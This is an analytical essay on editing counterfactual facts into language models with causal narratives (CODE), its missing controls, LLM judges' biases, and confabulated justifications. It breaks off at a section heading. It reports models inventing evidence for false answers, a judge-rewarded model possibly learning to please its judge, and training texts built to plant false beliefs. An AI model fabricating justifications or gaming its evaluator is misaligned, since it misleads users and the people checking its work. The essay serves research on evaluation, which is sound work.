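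The stories of Gao and colleagues have the same problem, and their dates add another. Gemini dates them in the near future, so the date of a 2027 story about a British election explains why the new prime minister is missing from the model's training data. The date alone might be enough to stop a teacher from calling the fact fictional.

Separating these ingredients would take control texts that contain some of them but not a relevant cause. For the cricket edit, they might look like this:

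| Control text | Example | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | "Cricket was created in Australia, not in England." | Whether rejecting the old answer is enough |
| Equal length, no cause | A 300-word news article about Australian cricket that gives the new origin, rejects the old one and explains neither | Whether length, repetition and news style are enough |
| Irrelevant cause | An article of the same length that says cricket is Australian because Sydney opened its harbour bridge in 1932 | Whether any text in the form of an explanation will do |
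| Date alone | A dated announcement that historians now credit Australia, with no reason | Whether it is enough to present the fact as recent |

Neither Li and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues included these controls. "Causal editing" would be the wrong name for what CODE does if the article without a cause worked as well as the full narrative. If that article worked only half as well, much of the benefit would come from including the cause.

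Some existing results bear on the question indirectly. The FictBio stories leave out the previous office-holder's name and still help the model when it reasons, so an explicit denial that names the old answer doesn't seem necessary. The teachers that doubted bare facts did so despite a notice to disregard their earlier knowledge, so a general denial isn't sufficient.

The realistic details of a news article may also matter little, at least for SDF. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and belief in the claims stayed about the same. In another experiment, they started with drafts that were vague, inconsistent and full of unfilled placeholders. Making the drafts state the claim more directly and agree with the universe context helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. If this carries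 over to CODE, stating the claim clearly could account for a good part of the narrative's effect. But it may not, because an SDF model trains on the documents, whereas a CODE teacher only has the article in its prompt.

### Why a cause might help

There are still good reasons to think that the causal explanation has some effect. One is that it accounts for the old answer. *The Unforgettable Fire* is known as a U2 album, and a model that has learned only "ABBA performed it" has no explanation for the connection to U2 when it recalls the band halfway through a response. The CODE article explains that U2 re-recorded ABBA's material.

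People seem to need a causal explanation too. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had participants read reports about a warehouse fire that first suggested a cause and later retracted it. Many participants kept relying on the retracted cause in their answers, but they relied on it less when the reports also offered an alternative cause. The experiment compares a denial alone with a denial plus a cause, which is one of the comparisons missing from the editing experiments.

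Language models may not work the way people do. Li and colleagues also motivate CODE with research on how people revise their causal models of the world, but this analogy is a reason to run the experiment and can't replace its result. If the analogy holds, supplying a cause should reduce self-refutation more than it raises accuracy. Qwen's results fit this prediction, since self-refutation fell by 49 percentage points and accuracy rose by 13. Llama's results don't, because the narrative had its largest effect on whether the model learned the fact.

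Giving a cause for an edit can also settle which other facts should change. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an edit alone often leaves this unclear. For example, one MQuAKE edit makes T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965, the author of *The Witcher*, a Polish fantasy series that began in the 1980s. The edit leaves open whether Eliot wrote it in English, whether it was a different book, and what Andrzej Sapkowski, the real author, did. In the story that Gao and colleagues generated, Sapkowski admits he took the character from a lost Eliot manuscript of the 1920s, which answers all three questions reasonably well.

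This advantage is real, but it probably explains little of what the experiments have measured, because the answers to most MQuAKE questions don't depend on the cause of the edited fact. For example, if cricket was created in Australia, the capital of the country where it was created is Canberra, regardless of what the colonial documents contain. To detect the benefit, a test would need questions whose answers do depend on the cause, such as when Eliot's version was written.

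A less interesting possibility is that a narrative helps only by giving the model more words to associate with the new answer. An article about cricket in Australia contains words such as "colonial", "Sydney" and "archive", and each may help the model link the question to the new answer. If so, a long article without a causal explanation should work just as well.

### Rationales in medical editing

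Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a related test with true medical facts in *Beyond Memorization*. They built a benchmark from medical exam questions that a model had answered wrongly, then edited the model with one of three texts for each question: the correct answer alone (such as "Cervical vertebrae"), a passage from a reference work or human-written explanation, or a rationale that the model had written itself with the reference in its prompt. They call the third method self-generated rationale editing.

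Editing in only the answer worked badly. On the larger of the two question sets, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA reached 46.6% accuracy on the edited questions and 41.6% on new clinical scenarios that need the same knowledge. Its accuracy on unrelated questions that it had previously answered correctly fell to 70.8%. Chen and colleagues report that rationales improved editing performance by up to 11.3% and helped across several models and editing methods, including locate-then-edit methods.

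Their argument for rationales comes from belief revision theory, the study in logic and philosophy of how a reasoner should take in new information while staying consistent. On this view, a reasoner needs an explanation before it can properly accept a surprising fact. But a medical rationale differs from a causal narrative in that it explains why an answer is correct and doesn't have to explain why the answer has changed.

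The design comes closer to isolating the explanation than CODE's does, because the reference passage is also longer than the answer and supports it. But the rationale differs from the passage in more than its reasoning. The model wrote the rationale, so it already assigns the wording a high probability, which probably makes it easier to learn. The rationale also goes from the question to the answer, as the model has to do in the test. A rationale of the same length with a faulty argument for the right answer would be a useful additional control.

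### Consistency without a narrative

If a narrative helps mainly by keeping the model's long outputs consistent, other training might have the same effect. Practice using the fact isn't enough, since Qwen's outputs still often contradicted themselves after CaKE, which trains on multi-hop data without causal narratives.

*EtCon*, short for "edit-then-consolidate", first fine-tunes the new fact into the model while limiting how far the model's behaviour can shift. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model's own reasoning when it arrives at the new answer, which makes such reasoning more likely. This method uses no teacher, so the model can't copy a teacher's expressions of doubt. But rewarding the right conclusion doesn't teach the model any particular explanation, so it might support "Australia" with any argument that leads there.

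Li and colleagues cite *EtCon* but didn't include it in their comparisons. Comparing the two methods on the same edits would show whether a model needs a narrative to stop contradicting itself, or only needs training on what it writes after the answer.

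## Does asking the model why show that it has learned the explanation?

A model trained on a causal narrative may keep to its new answer without having learned the cause. To test whether the model had learned it, Li and colleagues added "Why?" to the question about each edited fact, as in "Who performed The Unforgettable Fire? Why?" The prompt didn't include the narrative. A judge model compared the response with the narrative the training was based on.

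The resulting score, called rationale alignment, is the share of successful edits for which the model, when asked why, reproduces the cause given in the edit's narrative. The table gives CODE's scores as percentages, grouped by the length of the MQuAKE chains the edits came from.

| Model | Counterfactual, 2 hops | Counterfactual, 3 hops | Counterfactual, 4 hops | Real updates, 2 hops | Real updates, 3 hops |
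|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.5 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 96.8 | 98.8 |

The scores run from 66.0% to 86.5% on counterfactual edits and from 91.3% to 98.8% on real updates. Li and colleagues conclude that CODE permanently stores the logic of each change in the model's weights.

The chain lengths matter less than they seem to, because both "Why?" questions printed in the paper are single-hop. The 83.3% for Qwen therefore apparently applies to edits taken from four-hop chains, not to explanations of four-step inferences.

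In 23% to 34% of the successful counterfactual edits, Llama gave the new answer but not the narrative's cause, so a model can learn the answer from this training without learning the reason. Li and colleagues don't report what Llama wrote instead. It may have given a different reason, given no reason, or denied the new answer, and each would point to a different problem.

The score also leaves out failed edits. If 85% of edits succeed and 70% of those come with the right reason, the model gives both the right answer and the right reason for only about 60% of all edits. These numbers are roughly right for Llama on two-hop chains, where it answered 85.2% of single-fact questions correctly after CODE, although that figure includes unedited facts.

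### Three ways to give the right reason

Suppose the model says that cricket is Australian because of colonial documents from the 1790s, just as its narrative does. It could have arrived at this response in three ways:

- It recites. Training has tied the documents to questions about cricket's origin, and "Why?" brings them out, but the model makes no other use of them.
- It guesses. The model has learned only that cricket comes from Australia, and it makes up a likely reason on the spot.
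- It reasons from the cause. The model holds the discovery of the documents as a fact and draws on it whenever a question depends on it.

These accounts predict different behaviour, but mostly not in response to "Why?"

| What the model does | "Why?" when the narrative's cause is unusual | "Why?" when the cause is easy to guess | A new question whose answer depends on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
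| Recites | Gives the narrative's cause | Gives the narrative's cause | Answers as if it had never seen the cause |
| Guesses | Usually gives some other cause | Often gives the narrative's cause | Answers to fit whatever reason it makes up |
| Reasons from the cause | Gives the narrative's cause | Gives the narrative's cause | Answers correctly |

At best, then, rationale alignment can show whether a model is guessing, but not whether it is reciting the cause or reasoning with it.

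The response about ABBA is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't guessing. The CODE-trained Qwen wrote that ABBA's members had created the original vocal harmonies and that the re-recording with U2 came later. Both details are in the narrative, and a model that knew only the new answer would be unlikely to produce both.

Li and colleagues also point out that the student model condensed the article's roughly 300 words into a few sentences instead of repeating them word for word. They take this as proof that it had internalised the change. But the student trains on the teacher's short responses, not on the article. The teacher has already summarised the article, so a student that had memorised the teacher's explanation would also produce a short summary.

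Two of the printed responses suggest some rote learning. Qwen cited "newly found archival material and legal documents" both when asked only who performed the album and when also asked "Why?" The article, which the paper prints in slightly shortened form, doesn't mention legal documents, so the phrase probably comes from the training responses.

The cricket responses vary more. In one, documents from the 1790s describe a fully formed game in Australia. In another, English settlers in Australia formalised the rules in the 1790s, creating a distinctively Australian form of cricket. Neither response came from a "Why?" prompt, but they give different histories with the same date, which suggests that the model had learned the date more firmly than the cause.

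*Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined methods that edit a whole passage into a model. The edited models could recall the passage but couldn't answer questions about its individual facts or combine those facts in multi-hop reasoning. The paper attributes this to training on one fixed text, which CODE's on-policy stage avoids.

On-policy training has a related weakness, however. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* also reports that a model's own responses rarely mention facts that are new to it, so on-policy distillation has little to correct. It proposes inserting the missing facts into the student's text where they should have appeared. CODE has no such step, so if the student never starts to write about the colonial documents, the teacher's corrections may teach it little about what they contain.

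### Reasons that a model could guess

The invented causes of these edits are rather alike. The explanations that Li and colleagues print for cricket, ABBA and halfback all rely on archives or old documents. So does Gao and colleagues' story about Japanese baseball, which another language model wrote. Citing newly discovered records seems to be a standard way for a language model to explain why everyone was wrong about the past, so Qwen might well have come up with the same sort of reason unaided, even for an absurd edit.

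How much this inflates the scores depends on whether the judge accepts "historical records prove it" as a match for a particular set of master tapes. Li and colleagues print the prompts for their other judgements but not for this one.

Models do make up support for answers they have no evidence for. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) put false answers into prompts and checked whether models that accepted them claimed to know them independently. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, accepted that The Hague is in Douglas County and wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though there is no such village. Such claims appeared in 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's responses, or about 9% after correction, and in about 5% to 6% of responses from four other models.

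Models make things up more often when asked for a justification. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that had switched to a worse answer had to explain the switch. The most common kind of explanation, out of 3,578, was an argument for the new answer constructed after the fact. Some models appealed to other people's opinions when the prompt hadn't mentioned anyone. In both studies, the pressure to change the answer came from the prompt, not from training, so the percentages don't carry over to CODE, but asking "Why?" can still lead a model to make something up.

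Qwen hardly needed to invent anything to explain the "halfback" edit, which changes the word's sport from American football to association football. In the narrative, a museum issues a directive after archival research traces the term to nineteenth-century association football, where halfbacks played between the defenders and the forwards. When asked why, Qwen gave the nineteenth-century origin and the position on the field.

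Association football really had halfbacks in the nineteenth century, so Qwen could have learned all of this from ordinary text about the sport. The narrative added the museum, its directive and the historian it quotes, but the response mentions none of them. Li and colleagues still present the response as an example of successful rationale alignment.

The real updates have the same problem on a larger scale. After the edit about the Scottish government, Qwen was asked to describe Scotland, not to give a reason, and it explained that Nicola Sturgeon had resigned and Humza Yousaf had won the election to succeed her. This happened in 2023, and the models probably knew about many of the real updates before any edit. A model that already knows about Sturgeon's resignation can explain Yousaf's appointment without learning anything from a narrative.

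A model could do well when asked why a fact changed, even if it didn't know the history. Zhong and colleagues limited the real updates to six relations and described them all as changes of position, such as a new head of state. A stock explanation, that the predecessor left and the successor won the vote, fits a large share of such changes.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on counterfactual edits to the model's existing knowledge, which makes counterintuitive facts harder to learn. That may be true, but the reasons for real updates are also much easier to guess or remember. The scores of over 91% on real updates are therefore probably the weakest evidence that CODE teaches causes, even though they are the highest.

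### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues report rationale alignment only for CODE, not for the unedited models, the older editing methods, or the version of CODE they trained without narratives. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the score comes from guessing and prior knowledge.

That last version would make the most useful comparison. A tester would ask it "Why?" and grade its responses against narratives that neither it nor its teacher had seen. Suppose Qwen matched 85% of the narratives for real updates this way, but only 20% of those for counterfactual edits. Of its actual two-hop scores, the narrative would then account for about 12 percentage points on real updates (96.8 − 85) and about 66 on counterfactual edits (86.5 − 20). The lower score would be much the stronger evidence. (The 85% and 20% are made up for illustration.)

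Two other baselines need no training at all:

- Tell an unedited model to suppose that ABBA performed the album and ask it for the most likely explanation. The share of matches shows how easy the causes are to guess.
- Grade each response against the narrative for a different edit of the same kind, with the names removed. If a response about Scotland's government also matches the narrative about Israel's president, the judge is accepting generic reasons.

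Neither should take much work, because Li and colleagues have released their narratives and the "Why?" check is a separate option for analysing results in the *CODE* software.

Even a good baseline would only account for guessing. A tester has to ask something other than "Why?" to find out whether the model is reciting the cause or reasoning from it.

### Training two copies on different causes

One solution is to train two copies of a model on the same edited fact, each with a different cause, and then ask questions whose answers depend on the cause. There appears to be no published version of this test for edited facts, so the design below is a proposal and its results are invented.

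The test is possible because, as Hase and colleagues argue, a bare edit often leaves open which other facts should change. In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that models became less certain which country a city was in when told that it was near another city in a different country. They also found that models were generally more certain of their answers to related questions when given a description of an event behind an edit than when given the bare fact. Two narratives can therefore lead to the same new answer but different answers to other questions.

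For cricket, the two texts might be:

- Text A: An archivist in Sydney finds papers from the 1790s that describe a fully formed game of cricket.
- Text B: Archaeologists near Sydney dig up bats and stumps from the 1790s, with no writing on them.

Both texts say that cricket began in Australia and that placing its origin in England was a mistake. They have the same length, style and date, so the cause they give is the only important difference. One copy of the model trains on text A and the other on text B. Both copies then get the same questions.

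| Question | Answer after text A | Answer after text B |
|---|---|---|
| Would a scholar who can't read English need a translator to study the main evidence that cricket is Australian? | Yes | No |
| If a fire destroyed every old manuscript in Australia, could researchers still examine that evidence? | No | Yes |
| What is the capital of the country where cricket was created? | Canberra | Canberra |

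Neither text mentions translators or fires. To answer, the model has to recall the papers or the bats on its own and work out what follows from them. The answer that fits text A is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so a tendency to say "yes" can't produce a good result. The question about the capital is a check, because both copies should answer it equally well.

The result is a difference between two rates:

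effect = P(answer fits A | trained on A) − P(answer fits A | trained on B)

If the copy trained on text A gives the answer that fits A 70% of the time, and the copy trained on text B gives that same answer 15% of the time, the effect is 55 percentage points.

A model that guesses reasons from the new fact alone would have an effect of about zero, however good its guesses, because both copies have learned the same fact and would invent the same reasons. For example, if both imagined old papers, both might give the answers that fit text A 80% of the time, and the difference would be zero. The subtraction also removes the influence of anything the model knew before training.

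Also asking both copies "Why?" would distinguish all three accounts. The table shows possible results, with the rate after text A followed by the rate after text B.

| What the model does | Cites old papers when asked why | Gives the answer that fits A to new questions | Effect on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 0 points |
| Recites | 95%, 5% | 50%, 50% | 0 points |
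| Reasons from the cause | 95%, 5% | 70%, 15% | 55 points |

With text A alone, the guessing model would have a rationale alignment of 80%, about the same as CODE's scores on counterfactual edits.

### Making the comparison fair

One edit is too few to measure the effect reliably. With 100 edits and one question about each, the margin of error on the 55-point effect would be about 11 points either way. With ten edits, it would be about 36 points. Adding edits helps more than asking more questions about the same edit, because a model that hasn't learned the cause will probably get every question about it wrong.

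Training two copies for each of 100 edits would take only about 32 hours on one consumer graphics card, at CODE's 569 seconds for a single edit. CODE's generator could write the second set of narratives if its prompt specified a different cause.

The models should be allowed to write out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, learned made-up facts perfectly through fine-tuning. They combined pairs of these facts well when they could write out their reasoning, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. An effect of zero in a test without chain of thought might therefore mean only that the model can't combine two facts silently.

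With a chain of thought, a model might write down the explanation it was trained on and then draw a conclusion from it. This counts as using the explanation, though it makes reciting harder to distinguish from reasoning. The important test is whether the model brings up the content of its training documents when a question requires it but doesn't ask for it.

The questions also need testing before training. *New News* (2025) used questions whose answers depend on a hypothetical news item, and found that models did much better with the item in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on it. The tester can set an upper limit for the two-copy test in the same way, by putting text A or text B in the unedited model's prompt and measuring the effect. If that effect is 80 points, then 55 points after training is about two thirds of what the model can do with the text in its prompt. If it is only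 10 points, the questions are too hard or too vague, and a low effect after training wouldn't show that the model had failed to learn the explanation.

It can be hard to decide which answer a cause supports. Hase and colleagues warn that even experts may disagree about how much one fact should change the probability of another. The tester should therefore have several people read each text and answer the questions, and keep only the questions they agree on.

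Three further precautions concern the training itself:

- The tester should search the teacher's responses for the answers, as well as the two narratives. A teacher with text A in its prompt might happen to mention handwriting experts or translators, and the student could then learn the answer by rote.
- Only edits for which both copies state the new answer should count towards the effect. Otherwise, a more convincing cause could look as if it had taught better reasoning when it had only taught "Australia" more reliably. The tester should also report how many edits this rule excludes.
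- Two copies trained on the same text with different random seeds will differ a little by chance. The difference between them shows how large an effect has to be before it means anything.

The closest published experiment is probably a benchmark by Liu, Yu and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 write an event for each of 15,157 counterfactual edits, and used 500 of these for evaluation, with five questions each. In one event, the musician Toko Yasuda discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 after a career as a violinist. But each edit has only one event, and most of the sample questions, such as when Yasuda discovered this passion, are answered in the event text, so a model could answer them by reciting it. The training method they propose teaches the model to recite the event before it answers.

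For each edit, their benchmark includes five questions, one of which the text doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practised. The model should say that it doesn't know, but their own trained model did so for only 32% of these questions. Such questions would be worth adding to the two-copy test because they would show whether a model that has learned the cause also invents details around it.

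The test would also work for realistic updates, provided the model can't have already learned the true cause. Sturgeon's resignation is a poor choice, because a copy trained on a false account of it might use the real one instead. The fictional office-holders in FictBio would be better. In one narrative, the previous president could resign because of illness, and in the other, lose an election. The question could be whether the change of president shows that voters were unhappy with the government.

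The two copies could also answer the question about the forged cricket documents. The copy trained on the papers should move towards England because the forgery discredits its evidence, while the copy trained on the excavated bats should stay with Australia because its evidence is unaffected. If 60% of the copies trained on papers switched to England but only 20% of those trained on bats did, a general readiness to change answers whenever a question mentions a forgery couldn't explain the 40-point difference.

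## How reliable is a language model as the judge?

Nearly every score for CODE depends on another language model's verdict. Li and colleagues used a judge model to approve each training narrative. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to mark answers right or wrong, detect self-refutation and compare the edited model's reasons with its narrative. They report no human check of these verdicts. Errors by the judge would change the results, possibly by different amounts for different editing methods.

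### How the studies set up their judges

CODE gives its judge the question, the response and the answers that count as correct after the edit. It instructs the judge to treat those answers as the only authority, even if they conflict with the real world, and to consider only the response's final answer. The judge returns a pass or a fail.

For self-refutation, the judge decides separately, true or false, whether the response asserts the new answer, whether it denies that answer, and whether it ends on it. The judge also quotes the denial. Errors are fairly easy to trace because a program can check that the quote appears in the response, and a human reader can see which of the three decisions was wrong.

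Slocum and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. It compares each response with two descriptions, one of a world where the implanted claim is true and one of the real world. The prompt indicates which world is real for causal implications and Fermi estimates, but not for open-ended questions and downstream tasks.

Those last two prompts also differ in how they classify responses that mention neither the true claim nor the false one. Suppose that, out of 100 responses about baking, 30 clearly rely on the false 450°F, 10 on the true 350°F, and 60 mention neither. Under the prompt for causal implications, a response that leaves out the false claim generally counts as evidence of belief in the true one, so the model would score 30%. Under the prompt for Fermi estimates, such a response counts as ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues dropped ambiguous responses, so the model would score 30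 out of 40, or 75%. A higher rate on one test than on the other therefore doesn't show that the belief is stronger there.

Sutradhar and Roger reused this two-world prompt without telling the judge which world was real. They kept ambiguous responses in the denominator, so the same 100 responses would score 30%. For conversations in which a user pushes back, they used a different judge and told it which claim was false. They checked a sample of the judges' output by hand.

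They also used a judge to train one of their models, rewarding the model when the judge found that it acted on the false fact without citing the prompt. As they point out, this makes the resulting scores harder to trust, because the training may have taught the model to produce whatever the judge accepts.

In the medical editing study, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare 456 training rationales with their reference passages, and three people then reviewed a subset. The judge's average scores were between 4.90 and 5.00 out of 5, and it found invented claims in only six rationales. The human review strengthens the design, but it can't show much about how well the judge catches errors when there are so few to catch. A judge that approved everything would have given the same verdict on 450 of the 456 rationales. Adding some deliberately faulty rationales would have tested the judge better.

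### Judges that overrule the reference answer

CODE's instruction to ignore real-world knowledge may not always work. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models on questions after swapping each reference answer for a false one of the same type, much as MQuAKE's edits do. On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses correctly with the original references but only 49.8% with the swapped ones. Half of the responses matched the swapped reference, so a judge that rejected every response would have scored 50%.

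Neither detailed instructions nor prompting the judge to reason first solved the problem. But the judges did almost as well as usual when the swapped reference happened to match the answer they would have given. The problem therefore seems to come from the conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge, rather than from the grading procedure.

Some judges handle the conflict well. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging, and warns that stronger models may be worse. But it bases this warning on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts in other tasks, and the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge suggests the opposite.

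DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge in CODE, wasn't among the 13 judges, but CODE's results limit how often it can have been wrong. It accepted 89.2% of the CODE-trained Qwen's single-fact answers for two-hop counterfactual edits, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than 10.8% of them. It also can't have accepted many wrong answers, because unedited models scored only 0.5% on three-hop questions, even though wrongly accepting an answer to any one of a question's three phrasings would have counted the question as correct.

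The first limit applies only to CODE's responses. An older method might produce just "Australia", and the judge might reject that more readily than a response citing colonial documents. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fake references sway both model and human judges. This bias could exaggerate CODE's lead in accuracy, though only a very large bias could explain the gap between CODE's 67.0% and MEMIT's 10.3%.

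### How false flags add up

An edit counts as self-refuting if the judge flags any one of its responses, so small error rates can have large effects. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of sound responses, each edit gets eight responses, and the errors are independent. The share of sound edits that the judge would condemn is

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁸ ≈ 0.216, or 21.6%.

The 3% and the eight responses are illustrative. But 3% is not far-fetched for a judge model: in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a check of 30 verdicts by hand found one error, in which the judge had ignored the reference answer. (With only 30 checks, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.)

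CODE's results on real updates suggest a much lower error rate. The judge flagged 0.5% of those edits. If every flag was a mistake and the mistakes were independent, solving 1 − (1 − f)⁸ = 0.005 gives a false-flag rate f of about 0.06% per response. If the mistakes were concentrated on the same few edits, f could be as high as 0.5%, which is still far below 3%.

The responses behind this figure were probably easy to grade. The one about Scotland's government, for instance, contains no denial. Responses to counterfactual edits often mention the old answer to reject it, which a judge could more easily mistake for a denial of the new one. With eight independent responses, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the false-flag rate for CODE's worst counterfactual result, where the judge flagged 11.9% of edits. For AdaLoRA's 47.3%, the limit is 7.7%, which is too loose to be useful.

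None of this puts an upper limit on how many contradictions the judge misses. A judge that never flagged anything would give every method a perfect score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flags many responses, but someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged ones to find out what it overlooks.

### Can a judge recognise faulty reasoning?

Comparing explanations is harder than spotting a denial. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges on 450 solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators had approved every step of each solution, and a language model then replaced one step with a plausible-looking one that didn't follow. The judges first assessed single steps, given the steps before them, and then searched whole solutions for an error.

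| Judge | Faulty steps detected | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more faulty steps than any other judge, partly because it also flagged so many sound ones. When the judges had to find the faulty step in a whole solution, the best one, o4-mini, was right only 68.0% of the time.

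The judges also overrated solutions with missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still gave an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges rate a text as complete because it reads smoothly.

The same leniency would inflate rationale alignment. A judge that rewards coherence would probably pass Qwen's explanation of the "halfback" edit, which reads well but omits the details that only the narrative could have supplied. The percentages don't apply directly to CODE's judge, though, because these three judges date from 2025 and mathematical proofs differ from news stories.

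### Correcting a rationale score for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, there is a standard way to correct a score for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For rationale alignment, sensitivity is the share of truly matching explanations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matching ones that it rejects. Llama's lowest score was 66%, for edits from four-hop chains. Li and colleagues don't report either error rate, so assume for illustration a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70:

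(0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.65 ≈ 0.55

So only about 55% of the explanations would really match. If 55.4 of 100 responses match, the judge accepts 95% of those (52.6) and 30% of the other 44.6 (13.4), for a total of 66. A model that never gave the right cause would still score 30% with this judge.

The correction affects low scores much more than high ones. Qwen's score on the same kind of edits would fall only from 83.3% to 82%, so the gap between the two models would grow from 17 percentage points to about 27.

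On real updates, the formula turns Qwen's 96.8% into 103%, which is impossible. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 could never accept more than 95% of responses, so the assumed rates must be wrong for real updates. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used measured error rates, and 30 of its 35 corrected values still came out above 100%. It treats those values as a sign that the correction failed and relies on the uncorrected scores. Error rates should therefore be measured separately for each kind of edit and each editing method, since the methods produce such different text.

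Correcting a score also makes it less precise. If the 66% came from 200 edits, its margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. If people had labelled 100 matching and 100 non-matching explanations to measure the judge's error rates, the corrected 55% would have a margin of about 12 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because its denominator approaches zero. At a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, for example, each point of error in the observed score moves the corrected score by nearly seven points. It would be better to have people grade a sample of responses and use their verdicts directly.

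### Order, length and family resemblance

Judges also respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes 12 types of bias, including preferences for the first response and for the longer one. It looks only at cases that the judge originally got right, to separate bias from ordinary error. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length affected judges of text and images even more than order did, and that these judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores.

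*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly to them. Some of this research links the effect to how predictable a text is to the judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists "preference leakage" towards particular model families among the known biases.

Such overlaps are common in research on edited facts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote CODE's narratives, and a newer DeepSeek model graded the results. Slocum and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet both to argue against the edited models and to grade the debates.

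It is hard to say how much this matters. Much of the evidence on the effects of order and length comes from judges choosing between two responses, whereas CODE's judge grades one response at a time. Llama and Qwen wrote the responses it grades, so a preference for DeepSeek's style could affect the grades only through wording they had picked up from the narratives. For CODE, leniency towards incomplete explanations is probably the bigger problem. Order could matter more for the two-world judges, since one of the two descriptions has to come first.

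### A protocol for grading explanations

A study of edited facts could deal with most of these problems in five steps:

1. Hide the conditions from the judge. The judge shouldn't know which method produced a response or, in a two-world test, which world is real. The tester should also vary which description comes first. As its title indicates, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels saying who wrote a response can shift verdicts in either direction.
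2. Add decoy rationales. Instead of asking whether a response matches its narrative, show the judge four narratives for the same edit, only one of which the model trained on, and let it choose one or "none". For cricket, the decoys might credit a shipwreck, a diary and a set of excavated bats. A vague response about "historical evidence" should then get "none".
3. Have people label a sample of responses from every method, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each type, matching and non-matching, and then labelling more of whichever type contributes more to the uncertainty. If a method produces too few non-matching explanations, the tester can make some by swapping in the cause from a decoy.
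4. Use a second judge from a different developer, preferably one whose models didn't write the narratives, and have people settle the disagreements. The choice of grader can matter a great deal, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) suggests.
5. Report how often the judges agree with each other and with the people, and how much of that agreement could be chance. Two judges that each accept 95% of responses at random will agree 90.5% of the time. If they actually agree 92% of the time, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

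## When is the model's justification made up, and what are the risks?

Even a perfect judge model could only check whether a response matches the reason in the training text, not whether the reason is true or whether the answer depends on it. A justification is a confabulation if it cites evidence that doesn't exist or isn't the real source of the answer. A model with an edited fact can confabulate in three ways, and each needs a different check.

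| What the model does | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats evidence that its trainers invented | It credits an album to ABBA because of master tapes that nobody found | Look for the evidence in independent sources |
| Adds invented evidence of its own | It supports a one-sentence claim with a handbook that the claim doesn't mention | Compare the response with the text the model had, then look for the addition in independent sources |
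| States a reason that didn't produce its answer | It cites colonial documents for "Australia" but would say "Australia" without them | Change the reason and see whether the answer moves |

A model's stated reason can be true even if it didn't produce the answer. For example, the explanation that Humza Yousaf was appointed because Nicola Sturgeon resigned is historically correct, even if her resignation played no part in how the model produced his name.

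### Evidence that the trainers invented

In CODE's article about *The Unforgettable Fire*, the archivist who finds ABBA's master tapes is Carl Magnus Palm, a real biographer of the band. The article has him call the evidence "irrefutable".

When the CODE-trained Qwen cites this discovery as its reason, it does what it was trained to do, and Li and colleagues count the response as a success. A high rationale alignment on counterfactual edits therefore means that the model usually supports a false answer with an invented cause. Li and colleagues introduced the measure to rule out arbitrary justifications that the model makes up on the spot, but a justification that another language model made up earlier is no better supported.

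The background material from Wikidata makes the invented discovery harder to spot. A reader who looks up Palm, or the sound engineer whose estate he is supposedly cataloguing, will find that both are real people with the right connection to ABBA.

### Evidence that the model adds

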